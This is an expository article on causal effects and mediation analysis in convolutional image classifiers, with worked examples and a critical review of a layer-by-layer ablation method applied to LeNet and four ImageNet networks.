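# Layer-by-Layer Causal Effects of Components in Convolutional Image Classifiers

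## Convolutional networks, interventions and mediated effects

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model for data arranged in grids, especially images. A convolutional image classifier takes in a grid of pixel values and returns one score for each class on a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the thousand object categories of the ImageNet dataset. It computes the scores from the pixels through several layers of simple arithmetic, whose constants (the weights) come from training on labelled images. Anyone with a copy of the trained network can read every intermediate number, but reading millions of numbers is not enough to tell which parts of the network produce a given score. One way to find out is ablation, which means setting one component's output or weights to a fixed value, usually zero, leaving the rest of the network as trained, and running it again. The resulting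 change in the scores is a causal effect. The vocabulary for such effects comes largely from statistics and epidemiology, where researchers wanted to separate what a drug does by itself from what it does through its side effects.

### From image to logits

The first convolutional layer of a classifier has filters, each a small block of weights, often three or five pixels across. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value of the pixel beneath it, and adds up the products and a constant called the bias. It then moves the filter one step along and repeats. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might have −1 down the left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right, with no bias. On a patch of even brightness, the sum is 0. If the left column of the patch is black (0) and the right column is white (1), the sum is 3, and on the mirror image of that patch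 it is −3. Across the whole image, the filter therefore produces a map of where dark turns to bright from left to right. This map is called a channel or activation map, and a layer with six filters produces six of them.

Most networks then pass each number through a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeping positive values and turning negative ones into zero. In the example, this removes the bright-to-dark edges from the map. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The ReLU also causes most of the awkward cases below.

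A filter in the second layer spans all the channels of the first. Write a_j for channel j of one layer, b_k for the bias of filter k in the next, and w_kj for the slice of filter k that applies to channel j. With ∗ for the sliding multiplication, channel k of the next layer is

a_k = ReLU( b_k + Σ_j w_kj ∗ a_j ).

The slice w_kj is the connection, or edge, from channel j to channel k. Many networks also shrink the maps between convolutional layers by pooling, which replaces each small patch with its maximum or average. The final layers are fully connected. Each neuron in them holds a single number, a weighted sum of all the values in the previous layer. A "unit" is either one channel of a convolutional layer or one neuron of a fully connected layer.

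The last layer returns one number per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so an ablation's effect on the logits can differ from its effect on the probabilities. An ablation that lowers every logit by 3 leaves the probabilities unchanged. In a two-class network where the top class's logit leads by 10, lowering that logit by 3 only reduces the class's probability from 0.99995 to 0.9991. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, measure effects on the logits.

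In a plain network, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Residual networks, or ResNets, also have skip connections, which add a block's input, unchanged, to its output. A channel in a ResNet therefore reaches later layers by two routes, through the block's filters and through the skip connection.

### The network as a causal graph

A causal model consists of variables and functions, where each function computes one variable from its parents, the variables that directly affect it. The model can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph, a diagram with arrows from parents to children and no loops. Doctors and economists have to guess the graph and defend their guess, but a trained classifier's program specifies it, because every number in a layer comes from a known function of earlier numbers. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a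 survey of causal methods for studying neural networks, therefore treats the whole computation graph as the causal graph.

How coarse to make the nodes remains open. Every position of every channel could be its own node. In the supplement to their paper, Ahmad and colleagues instead use whole channels as nodes in convolutional layers and single neurons in fully connected ones, so an intervention on a channel affects it at every position in the image.

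The do-operator, introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, describes an intervention on such a graph. The expression do(Z = z) means replacing the function that computes Z with the constant z and leaving every other function unchanged. This differs from selecting the cases in which Z happens to equal z. Suppose a channel has high values on stripes. Images on which the channel is zero are mostly images without stripes, and their zebra logits will be low for many reasons besides this channel. Setting the channel to zero on a photograph of a zebra changes only the channel and whatever depends on it. The intervention is also exact, and in *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) contrast networks in this respect with weather, brains and economies, whose small parts nobody can measure and set with perfect precision.

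### Total, direct and indirect effects

In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, Pearl (2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches in some patients, who then take aspirin, which also affects the disease. Aspirin is the mediator, the variable through which part of the drug's effect passes. The total effect of the drug includes the effect of the extra aspirin. The direct effect is the change if patients take the drug but each takes only as much aspirin as they would have without it. The indirect effect is the change if patients don't take the drug but each takes as much aspirin as they would have with it.

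Now let a unit in a network take the place of the drug and some later component the place of aspirin. Write a₀ for the unit's original value on one image and a₁ for its replacement value, which here is zero. M(a) is the value of the mediator when the unit has value a, and Y(a, m) is the class logit when the unit has value a and the mediator value m. Then

total effect = Y(a₁, M(a₁)) − Y(a₀, M(a₀)),

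direct effect = Y(a₁, M(a₀)) − Y(a₀, M(a₀)),

indirect effect = Y(a₀, M(a₁)) − Y(a₀, M(a₀)).

A negative value means that removal lowers the class score. Pearl calls the second and third of these effects "natural" because the mediator takes a value that the system itself would produce. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, call the second the "pure direct effect" and credit it to a 1992 article by James Robins and Sander Greenland. Pearl also defines a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter sets the mediator to the same level for everyone.

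An effect is direct only relative to a chosen mediator. An effect that bypasses one channel may still pass through many others. In a plain network, holding the entire next layer at its original values blocks every path to the output, so the direct effect is zero by construction. If a skip connection goes around that layer, the direct effect can be nonzero.

These quantities are hard to measure in medicine. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that when an exposure and an intermediate interact to cause disease, even a trial that randomizes both the exposure and a block on the intermediate cannot separate the direct and indirect effects. Pearl explains that one would have to observe the same patients both treated and untreated. With a network, one can run the same image repeatedly, with any component set to any value.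 Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, make this point for language models. Four runs per image are enough to compute all the effects above: the original run, a run without the unit, a run without the unit but with the mediator restored to its original value, and a run with the unit in place and the mediator set to its value from the second run.

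In a network small enough to work through by hand, one unit has value a = 2. A later unit computes m = ReLU(3a − 2) = 4, and the logit is y = m + a = 6, as if a skip connection carried a around m. The last column of the table uses y = ReLU(m + a − 3) as the final step instead.

| Run | a | m | m + a | ReLU(m + a − 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| a removed, m recomputed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
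| a removed, m held at 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| a kept, m set to 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

With y = m + a, removing the unit lowers the logit from 6 to 0, a total effect of −6. The direct effect is 4 − 6 = −2 and the indirect effect is 2 − 6 = −4, which add up to the total effect.

### When the parts do not add up

With the extra ReLU, the total effect is 0 − 3 = −3. The direct effect is 1 − 3 = −2 and the indirect effect is 0 − 3 = −3, which add up to −5. This sum differs from the total effect because the logit y is above zero only when m and a together exceed 3, so losing either contribution lowers y more when the other is still present. Once m is gone, y is already zero and losing a has no further effect. The direct and indirect effects are both measured from the intact network, so their sum counts part of the drop in y twice.

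The identity that does hold comes from removing things in sequence. First take away a with m held at 4: y falls from 3 to 1. Then let m drop to 0 while a stays at zero: y falls from 1 to 0. The two steps are −2 and −1, and they must add up to −3 because the second starts where the first ended. Pearl states this with effects of the reverse change, from a₁ back to a₀:

total effect (a₀ → a₁) = direct effect (a₀ → a₁) − indirect effect (a₁ → a₀).

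In the example, the reverse indirect effect is the gain from restoring m while a is still missing, which is +1. Subtracting it from the direct effect of −2 gives the total effect, −3. If m is removed first instead, its loss accounts for −3 and the loss of a for 0, so the order determines which component the overlap is attributed to. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* calls the −3 from losing m first a "pure" natural indirect effect, and the −1 from losing m after a a "total" one.

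One can also keep the plain sum and add the missing piece. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, splits a total effect into a direct effect, a pure indirect effect and a mediated interactive effect. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for the last of these, which in the notation above reads

Y(a₁, M(a₁)) − Y(a₀, M(a₁)) − Y(a₁, M(a₀)) + Y(a₀, M(a₀)).

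For the second network this is 0 − 0 − 1 + 3 = +2, and −2 − 3 + 2 = −3. For the first it is 0 − 2 − 4 + 6 = 0. Pearl derives the simple sum for linear models, but a model doesn't have to be linear for the sum to hold. It holds for the first network, which contains a ReLU inside m, because the network's last step only adds m and a.

The error can also run the other way. Let y = 2 − ReLU(2 − m − a), which equals m + a up to a ceiling of 2. The original logit is 2, and it stays at 2 if we remove a and hold m fixed, or if we keep a and set m to zero. The direct and indirect effects are therefore both zero, yet removing the unit and letting m respond lowers the logit to 0. Either route alone is enough to keep the logit at 2, so testing one route at a time would detect no effect. Epidemiologists know the same pattern from a drug that must first activate a protein and then act jointly with it. As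 *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* describes, the drug has no effect without the activated protein and the protein has none without the drug, so both partial effects are zero but the total effect is not.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023) describes the average total effect of an input as the sum of its direct and indirect effects, although under the paper's own definitions this is not true when there is an interaction. Vig and colleagues found that the sum was close to the total in the language models they tested, which they called surprising given how nonlinear those models are. Their finding covers one behaviour in one family of models, so it does not justify subtracting a direct effect from a total effect in an image classifier and calling the remainder indirect. The mediated fraction, the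 share of a total effect that disappears when a chosen later component stays at its original value, is one third in the second network, even though the indirect effect there is as large as the total.

### Averaging over images

Everything so far concerns a single image. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean over many. In the notation of Ahmad and colleagues,

ATE = E[ y | do(z₁) ] − E[ y | do(z₀) ],

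where z₁ is the intervention, z₀ leaves the network alone, and E is the average over images of one class. The same component can therefore have one ATE for the digit 3 and quite another for the digit 8.

An ordinary classifier returns the same logits every time it runs on the same image with the same intervention, apart from rounding differences, so the effect measured on each image has no experimental error. The only randomness comes from the choice of images. If the effects have a standard deviation of 2 logits across images, the mean over 100 randomly chosen images has a standard error of 0.2 logits. This standard error applies only to images of the same kind and to the same trained network. If a network with the same design is trained from different random starting weights, the channel with the same number may do something entirely different.

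An average also mixes how strongly a unit matters with how often it is active. Suppose the first small network processes three images, with a = 2, a = 0.5 and a = 0. The logits are 6, 0.5 and 0, so removal has effects of −6, −0.5 and 0. The ATE is about −2.2, which is not close to the effect on any of the three images. Two thirds of the effect on the first image is indirect, while the whole effect on the second is direct because m is already zero.

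### Two questions called mediation

Vig and colleagues brought mediation analysis to language models, asking a question close to Pearl's. They changed the input and treated a network component as the mediator. After the words "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio rather than the difference, which gives 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To measure the direct effect, they changed the word but held a chosen neuron at its value for "nurse". To measure the indirect effect, they kept "nurse" in the text but set the neuron to its value for "man". An image version might replace the grass behind a dog with sand and measure how much of the change in the dog logit passes through one channel.

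In ablation studies, the researcher removes a component while keeping the image the same, and the layers after that component are the mediators. Ahmad and colleagues use the term this way when they write that the effects of interventions in earlier layers are "mediated by the responses of hidden neurons" in later layers, whereas an intervention in the last hidden layer affects the outputs directly.

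The effect a unit mediates can differ completely from the effect of removing it. Suppose a channel has the value 2 for both the dog on grass and the dog on sand. It carries none of the effect of changing the background, so its mediated effect is zero. Removing it may still lower the dog logit by 6 on both images.

The terms also overlap confusingly. Mueller and colleagues define the indirect effect as the output with a component at its natural value minus the output with the component at some other value, often zero. When that value is zero, the indirect effect is the total effect of removing the component with the sign reversed, so one paper may report an indirect effect of +6 and another a total effect of −6 for the same pair of runs. The terms differ because the indirect effect treats the input as the cause, acting through the component, while the total effect treats the component itself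 as the cause.

### Units, edges and partial removal

Removing a unit sends the replacement value to every later component that receives the unit's output. An edge intervention changes only the connections to chosen units in the next layer. In the first small network, a has one edge to m and one to y. Cutting the edge to y leaves m at 4 and gives a logit of 4, a change of −2. Cutting the edge to m turns m into ReLU(−2) = 0 and gives a logit of 2, a change of −4. These changes are again the direct and indirect effects, because a cut edge delivers zero, which is also the unit's replacement value. Pearl's path-specific effects generalise this by passing the new value along some edges and the original value along the rest.

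Cutting all of a unit's edges to the next layer is the same as setting its output to zero if it has no other outgoing connections. In a ResNet, a skip connection can carry the channel past the cut. Setting the unit's filter to zero can also have a different effect, because the bias b may remain. If only a ReLU follows, the channel then has the value ReLU(b) at every position, which is zero only when b is zero or negative.

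An intervention can also weaken a connection without removing it. Ahmad and colleagues replace a weight w with βw, where β = 0 removes the connection and a value between 0 and 1 weakens it. Geiger and colleagues call an intervention hard if it fixes a variable at a constant and soft if it gives the variable a new function. Setting a channel to zero is therefore a hard intervention, while halving it is a soft one because its value still varies with the image.

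Scaling up the effect of attenuating a component does not reliably give the effect of removing it. In the first small network, setting β = 0.9 on both of a's edges lowers the logit from 6 to 5.2, a drop of 0.8. Ten times that drop would be 8, but full removal lowers the logit by only 6 because m reaches zero along the way and cannot fall any further. Halving both weights already lowers the logit by 4.

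## Removing one channel's connections in a digit classifier

Ahmad and colleagues posted their method for tracing causal effects through a classifier in May 2023 and presented it at WACV, a computer vision conference, in 2024. They explain it on LeNet, a small convolutional network that Yann LeCun's group developed to read handwritten digits. Their LeNet classifies MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9. The network has no skip connections and is small enough that every hidden unit can be tested in seconds.

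The usual LeNet has two convolutional layers, conv1 with 6 channels and conv2 with 16, followed by two fully connected layers, fc1 with 120 neurons and fc2 with 84. That makes 226 hidden units. A final layer, fc3, computes the ten logits from fc2.

### The intervention

Take a unit j in one layer and a chosen set of target units in the next, and write w_j for the weights on the edges from j to those targets. Ahmad and colleagues define the treatment effect of changing these weights on an image x as

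TE_j(x) = ŷ(x | w_j = u₁) − ŷ(x | w_j = u₀),

where ŷ stands for the logits and every other weight keeps its trained value. The new weights have the form u = βw_j. Removal (β = 0, so that u₁ = 0 and u₀ = w_j) is the default, and attenuation (β between 0 and 1) serves as a check on whether the results depend on the strength of the intervention. The definition assumes that the network's predictions agree with the true labels, so the effects describe digits that LeNet classifies correctly.

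In the last hidden layer, the formula reduces to one multiplication. The logit for 3 is a bias plus the sum of v_j a_j over the 84 units of fc2, where a_j is a unit's value and v_j its weight to that logit. Cutting the edge changes the logit by exactly −v_j a_j, so a unit with value 4 and weight 0.5 takes 2 logits with it. One layer down, a cut changes the inputs of several fc2 units, whose ReLUs may or may not pass the change on, and the only way to find the effect is to run the network again. (The 1998 LeNet used a smooth squashing function, but modern copies usually have ReLUs, and the examples below assume them.)

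An edge from a channel is a block of weights. In the standard design, each conv2 channel is a 5 × 5 map after pooling, so its edge to each fc1 neuron consists of 25 weights. Cutting that edge sets all 25 to zero.

### From the class score down to the pixels

The procedure, which the paper calls Algorithm 1, builds a separate graph for each class. For the digit 3 it runs as follows.

1. Cut the edge from one fc2 unit to the logit for 3, run the images of 3, record how that logit changes on each, and restore the edge. Do the same for the other 83 units.
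2. Test each unit's effects for significance. A unit whose removal significantly lowers the score enters the graph as "critical". A unit whose removal significantly raises it goes on a separate list of harmful units. The rest drop out.
3. Move down to fc1. For each of its 120 units, cut all the edges to the critical fc2 units at once, leave the edges to the other fc2 units alone, and apply the same test.
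4. Continue with conv2, cutting only the edges to critical fc1 units, and then with conv1, cutting only the edges to critical conv2 channels.

The published graph for the digit 3 has 13 critical fc2 units, so each fc1 unit loses 13 of its 84 outgoing edges in step 3. Eight fc1 units pass the test, so each conv2 channel then loses 8 of its 120 edges. Eight conv2 channels pass, so each conv1 channel loses 8 of its 16 edges, and three conv1 channels pass.

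Ahmad and colleagues report that the whole procedure takes 23 seconds for one digit, using 100 images and a single graphics card. They justify selecting edges on the grounds that trying all the possible connections of every unit would be intractable in a large network. But selecting edges takes as many runs as cutting all of a unit's outgoing edges together. Both need one altered run per image for each unit, or 226 runs per image in LeNet. Their reasoning is a good argument only against testing edges one at a time, since even LeNet has about 12,000 edges between its hidden units. Selecting edges also changes which effect the experiment measures.

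### Reading the heatmaps

Ahmad and colleagues show the average treatment effects for the digits 3, 7 and 8 in three heatmaps. The units of each layer run along the vertical axis, and each cell's colour shows the mean change in the output, over images of that digit, when the unit's connections are removed. Units with negative values support the digit, while those with positive values work against it.

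The scale of the colours is uncertain. The conference version describes them as the change in the model's outputs, while in the preprint Ahmad and colleagues describe them as relative to the original outputs. Suppose the average logit is 12 for 3s and 8 for 7s, and removing a unit lowers both by 0.6. The two cells would have the same colour under the first description but values of −0.05 and −0.075 under the second. The text gives no effect sizes, so the maps can show which units in a layer stand out for a digit, but they are a poor guide to how much removing a unit changes the logits.

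Comparing layers by colour is also risky. A cell in fc2 shows the effect of removing one connection to one logit, whereas a cell in conv1 shows the effect of removing several blocks of weights that carry the output of one sixth of the layer. Channels in conv1 would therefore tend to have larger effects even if every unit in every layer carried an equal share of its layer's signal. A pale cell is ambiguous because opposite effects can cancel. If removing a channel lowers a logit by 1 on 3s with a flat top and raises it by 1 on 3s with a round top, and the two kinds are equally common, its cell has the same colour as the cell of a channel with no effect.

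### What the significance test measures

Ahmad and colleagues write their criterion as P{TE = 0} < α, with α = 0.05. Taken literally, P{TE = 0} is the probability that the effect is zero, which a t-test does not give. A t-test gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a mean at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true mean were zero. The conference version uses a two-sided t-test and the preprint uses a z-test, but the choice matters little with 100 images, because the thresholds are 1.98 and 1.96 standard errors.

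Since the effect on each image is exact, the only uncertainty in the test comes from the choice of images. The test is for whether the mean effect would differ from zero over all images of this kind, and the result depends heavily on the number of images. Suppose that removing a unit has a mean effect of −0.02 logits with a standard deviation of 0.3. With 100 images, the standard error is 0.03 and the mean is 0.67 standard errors below zero, which is not significant. With 1,000 images, the standard error is 0.0095, the mean is 2.1 standard errors below zero, and the same unit is classed as critical. Ahmad and colleagues call such units "necessary (or critical)", but a drop of 0.02 logits reduces the odds of the digit against any other by only 2%, if the other digit's logit stays the same, and would almost never change the prediction.

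The preprint does not state how many images went into the LeNet graphs. The 23-second timing used 100 images per class. The preprint justifies the z-test by the large number of training images. MNIST has about 6,000 per digit, enough for a mean effect of 0.008 logits to pass the test in the same example.

In fc2, the test statistic doesn't depend on the size of a unit's weight. The effect on each image is −v_j a_j, so the mean and standard deviation of the effect both scale with the size of the weight v_j, which cancels in their ratio. A unit with a weight of 0.001 gets the same test statistic as a unit with a weight of 1 if they have the same values on the images. Because a ReLU never gives a negative value, a unit with any positive weight to the logit for 3 will pass if it is active often enough. With 100 images, it is enough for the unit to be active on four of them at equal strength.

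The same cancellation applies to attenuation. Halving an edge instead of cutting it halves both the mean and the standard deviation, so the value of β cannot change which fc2 units pass. Ahmad and colleagues found that their graphs for larger networks were stable under different values of β, and they take this as a sign that the retained signals are trustworthy. In the last hidden layer, however, the cancellation alone guarantees that stability.

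All this assumes that the test compares each unit's mean effect with that unit's own variance across images. The main paper reads this way, since it describes a distribution of effects for every unit and a null hypothesis that intervening on the unit changes nothing. In the supplement, however, Ahmad and colleagues write that the test takes into account the "mean and variance over all possible changes in one subgraph", where a subgraph is two adjacent layers and the edges between them. On this reading, the test pools the effects of all 84 fc2 units, and a unit is critical if its effect stands out from the pool. If the pool has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 logits, a unit needs an effect of about −1 logit to qualify, and one with an effect of −0.02 won't, however many images there are. The size of the weight then matters again, but a layer in which every unit mattered equally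 would have no critical units.

The published counts don't show which test produced them. If the test uses each unit's own variance, nearly every active fc2 unit with a positive weight should pass, so 13 of 84 seems few, although a network with many inactive units could give that number. If the test compares each unit with a pool of units whose distribution is roughly bell-shaped, only about two of the 84 should fall far enough below the mean. A test that pools the variance but still divides it by the number of images would give a count between these two. The code would help identify the test, which matters because the first test selects for consistent effects and the second for large ones.

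Neither description includes a correction for the number of tests. The supplement mentions controlling type I error (false positives), but 84 tests at the 5% level would produce about four false positives if no unit had an effect. On average, two of these would have a negative sign and enter the graph, where they would become targets for the next layer. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by 84, which raises the threshold to about 3.4 standard errors. The unit with an effect of −0.02 would then need about 2,650 images to pass instead of about 860.

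*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, without correcting for multiple comparisons, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The paper repeats the exercise with a language model whose weights are random, and finds "significant" correlations between its activations and the sentiment of film reviews. The correction would remove those correlations, but not effects that are large compared with chance and no larger than in a random network. The LeNet test seems open to this problem. In an untrained LeNet, about half of the weights from fc2 to the logit for 3 are positive, and every reasonably active fc2 unit with a positive weight would pass a test based on its own variance. Algorithm 1 could then return a graph for a network that cannot tell a 3 from an 8. Running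 it on a LeNet with random weights would show how much of the published graph is due to training.

### The graphs for 3 and 8

The supplement shows the graphs for two digits and numbers the critical units, so readers can count how many units the two digits share. The last column of the table gives the overlap expected if the same numbers of units were picked at random. For fc2, this is 13 × 14 / 84, or about 2.2.

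| Layer | Units | Critical for 3 | Critical for 8 | Critical for both | Critical for either | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| conv2 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| fc1 | 120 | 8 | 12 | 3 | 17 | 0.8 |
| fc2 | 84 | 13 | 14 | 5 | 22 | 2.2 |

Digits 3 and 8 depend on the same three conv1 channels (0, 2 and 4), and all four conv2 channels that are critical for 8 are also critical for 3. In the fully connected layers, most critical units are critical for only one of the digits. This fits a common view that early layers in image classifiers detect edges and strokes needed for every class, while later layers specialise.

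The evidence for that view is weaker than it looks in the table. The shared fraction is bound to look larger in small layers, where the algorithm keeps up to half of the units. Random picks would overlap at least as much as observed in 5% of cases for conv1, and in between 3% and 4% of cases for each of the other layers. By this measure, the overlap in conv1 is no more remarkable than the overlap in fc2. The convolutional layers do differ in that their overlaps are as large as the numbers of critical units allow, while those in fc1 and fc2 are less than 40% of the maximum.

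The layers also don't provide independent evidence. When the algorithm tests conv1 for the digit 8, it cuts the edges to conv2 channels 4, 6, 7 and 10, and for the digit 3 it cuts the edges to those four channels and four more. Because the interventions are so similar, the algorithm could easily identify the same conv1 channels for both digits.

Random picking is also a weak baseline, because some channels in a trained network are active on nearly every image and others on almost none, so two graphs will tend to share the active ones whatever the digits are. The digits 3 and 8 are an unusual pair, since an 8 is close to a 3 with its left side closed. The shared units might respond to the curves on the right that both digits have, or they might matter for all ten digits. The graph for 7, which has no such curves, would help to separate these explanations, but the paper includes only its heatmap.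 Computing the graphs for all ten digits would take about four minutes, at 23 seconds a digit, and would allow all 45 pairs to be compared.

A comparison of the digit 3 with itself is also missing. If one ran the algorithm separately on two halves of the images of 3, units near the threshold would pass in one half and fail in the other. An overlap of 5 fc2 units between the digits 3 and 8 would look fairly high if the two halves shared only 8 of their 13 units, but low if they shared all 13.

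The two graphs show that the procedure picks out different units for different digits in this trained LeNet, especially in the later layers, but not how common that is in other LeNets. Unit numbers don't correspond between training runs, so only counts and overlaps could be compared, and one network isn't enough to estimate how much those vary.

### Supporting a score and recognising a digit

Five fc2 units (31, 47, 70, 71 and 80) are critical for both 3 and 8. Each raises the logit for 3 on images of 3 and the logit for 8 on images of 8, but this does not show that they help LeNet tell the two digits apart. In fc2 the algorithm cuts only a unit's edge to the class being tested, so it does not measure the unit's effect on the other logits. Suppose that on images of 3, one of these units adds 1 to the logit for 3 and 2 to the logit for 8. Cutting its edge to the logit for 3 lowers that logit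 by 1, so the unit counts as critical for 3, even though removing the unit altogether would increase the lead of 3 over 8 by 1.

The same gap affects an experiment with the harmful units. Ahmad and colleagues masked increasing portions of the LeNet units they had found harmful to each digit and plotted a test accuracy curve for each digit. They report that masking these units improves class prediction without retraining. Accuracy on the digit itself probably does improve, because the algorithm chose units whose removal raises that digit's score. But a unit that lowers the logit for 3 may also help the network classify images of 8. If each curve covers only images of its own digit, it leaves out the 8s that the altered network now misclassifies as 3s. Accuracy on all ten digits after each masking would show whether LeNet had become better at recognising 3s or only more likely to predict them.

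### What the top-down selection misses

To test an fc1 unit for the digit 3, the algorithm removes the unit's edges to the 13 critical units of fc2 and keeps its edges to the other 71. The measured effect therefore excludes anything the unit contributes through those 71 edges, so it can differ from the total effect of removing the unit in size and even in sign.

The missing contributions can add up. Suppose that 20 of the discarded fc2 units each add 0.01 logits to the score for 3, too little for any of them to pass, and that all 20 output zero when a certain fc1 unit is removed. Removing that fc1 unit would lower the score by 0.2 logits, ten times the effect that became significant with 1,000 images, but the algorithm would record no effect.

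Harmful units can reverse the sign of an effect. Suppose an fc1 unit drives one critical fc2 unit that adds 1 to the logit for 3 and one harmful fc2 unit that subtracts 1.5. Cutting only the edge to the critical unit lowers the logit by 1, so the fc1 unit enters the graph as critical. Removing the fc1 unit entirely would raise the logit by 0.5.

The hardest case to see is a unit that matters because it keeps another unit inactive. Suppose an fc2 unit h responds to a closed left side and feeds the logit for 3 with a weight of −2, while an fc1 unit p responds to the gap on the left of a 3 and switches h off. In symbols, h = ReLU(1 − p), with p = 1 on every 3. Then h is zero on all images of 3, so cutting its edge to the logit changes nothing. The algorithm discards that edge in the first step and never tries cutting the edge from p to h. But removing p would set h to 1 and lower the logit by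 2. The network recognises a 3 partly by keeping h inactive, and a search that starts from the units actively supporting the score will not find p.

Removing one unit at a time can also miss redundant units. Suppose a second fc1 unit q can also switch h off, so that h = ReLU(1 − p − q), and p and q both equal 1. Removing either one then has no effect, but removing both causes a 2-logit drop. Researchers who look for circuits in language models call this an OR gate. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested three search methods on a toy network with such a gate, and none of them found both inputs. The paper's own method permanently removes connections as it proceeds, so it discarded the first input and then had to keep the second. Algorithm 1 restores each unit before testing the next, so it would discard both. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in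 Language Models* (2025) proves more generally, for simple gates, that removal finds all the inputs of a gate that needs every one of them, but not all the inputs of an OR gate. Restoring components to a disrupted network does the reverse.

Cutting a conv2 channel's edges to the eight critical fc1 units changes those units, and they pass the change on to all 84 fc2 units, including the 71 that the algorithm discarded. The measured effect therefore excludes paths through discarded fc1 units but includes paths through discarded fc2 units. This makes it neither the channel's total effect nor its effect through the published graph. The strength of a chain of critical units from conv1 to the output has not been measured.

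Most of these gaps could be filled with little computation in a network as small as LeNet. Cutting all of each unit's outgoing edges would take the same 226 runs per image and give total effects to compare with the selective ones. A large difference between the two would point to discarded units that matter. This comparison would reveal p in the first version of the example. Finding p and q in the redundant version requires removing units in pairs, and LeNet has 25,425 pairs. At the speed Ahmad and colleagues report, testing them all on 100 images would take about 45 minutes.

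## The same method on four ImageNet networks

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether Algorithm 1 works on classifiers of ordinary size by running it on four networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet18 and ResNet50V2 are residual networks with 18 and 50 layers, MobileNetV2 was designed for phones, and ConvNeXt-tiny is the smallest version of a convolutional network from 2022. They also replaced each network's last layer and fine-tuned the networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

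They split the validation images in two, using one part to find the graphs and the other to test them. A unit can pass the significance test by luck on particular images, and that luck doesn't carry over to new ones. But ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class, so an even split would leave 25 for finding a graph. With 25 images, a unit needs a mean effect about twice as large as with 100 to count as critical. The paper doesn't give the number of images per class used to find the graphs, and its timing runs used 100 per class, more than the validation set contains.

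Cutting edges also works differently in the larger networks. In the two ResNets, cutting a channel's edges to the next block's filters can leave a skip connection intact. MobileNetV2 and ConvNeXt have "depthwise" layers, in which each filter takes a single channel as input, so a channel that feeds such a layer has only one edge to cut. If the unit that edge leads to isn't critical, Algorithm 1 as written has nothing to cut and records no effect, although in ConvNeXt a skip connection may still carry the channel's output to later layers. The paper doesn't explain how its code handles skip connections or depthwise layers.

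### Changing the strength of the cut

Ahmad and colleagues tested the stability of the graphs by running the algorithm 1,000 times with different values of β, the factor that multiplies a connection's weights. They increased β in small steps from near 0 to about 0.5, so every run removed at least about half of a connection's strength. Of the units that the algorithm identified as critical in at least one run, it identified 98% to 100% in every run. They conclude that the signals in the graphs are trustworthy and that the method is not sensitive to the choice of intervention.

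The runs are good evidence that the choice between halving and cutting a connection makes little difference, but weak evidence that the signals are trustworthy. As with LeNet, β cannot affect the test in the last hidden layer, and it has little influence in earlier layers if the cut switches few of the later ReLUs on or off. Pooling the variance over a whole layer wouldn't help, because β scales all the effects in the layer by about the same factor.

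Almost no units were critical at β = 0 but not at β = 0.5. This answers one worry about ablation, that removing a connection completely might make a network behave erratically. If it did, there would probably be more such units.

The description mentions no change between runs other than β. If the images stayed the same, a unit that entered the graph by chance would enter it all 1,000 times. For example, a unit whose true mean effect is 2.5 standard errors below zero would pass the test on about 70% of new sets of images, but if it passed on one set, it would pass on that set again at almost any β.

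Comparing graphs from two halves of the images would be a more demanding test, but it is missing here, as it is for LeNet. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. Their explanations are small sets of named concepts, such as "harbour", that are necessary or sufficient for a prediction. They randomly divided the images showing one behaviour, such as correctly classified ships, into two groups and found that the most frequent explanations were stable across the groups in most cases. The graphs of Ahmad and colleagues might be just as stable, but varying β cannot show whether they are.

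### Masking the critical units

The masking experiment comes closer to testing the graphs' content. For each of ten ImageNet classes, Ahmad and colleagues ranked the critical units in every layer by the size of their effects, masked the top few per cent, and measured accuracy on test images of that class. Masking less than 20% of the critical units drastically reduced average accuracy in all four networks. The fall was clearest in the smaller networks, ResNet18 and MobileNetV2.

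Masking half of the critical units removed at most 3.8% of a network's units on average. The whole critical set is therefore at most about 7.6% of the network's units, and a fifth of that set is at most about 1.5%. ResNet18 has about 3,900 channels in its 17 main convolutional layers, so 1.5% is about 60 channels, or three or four per layer.

This is evidence that the selected units matter together. The algorithm tests each unit with the others in place, and effects measured that way may not predict what happens when many units are removed at once. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) makes this point about paths through a network. If there are k paths, one path's effect can differ for each of the 2^(k−1) combinations of other paths that are intact or replaced. With ten paths there are 512 combinations, and cutting one path in an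 otherwise intact network measures its effect in only one of them.

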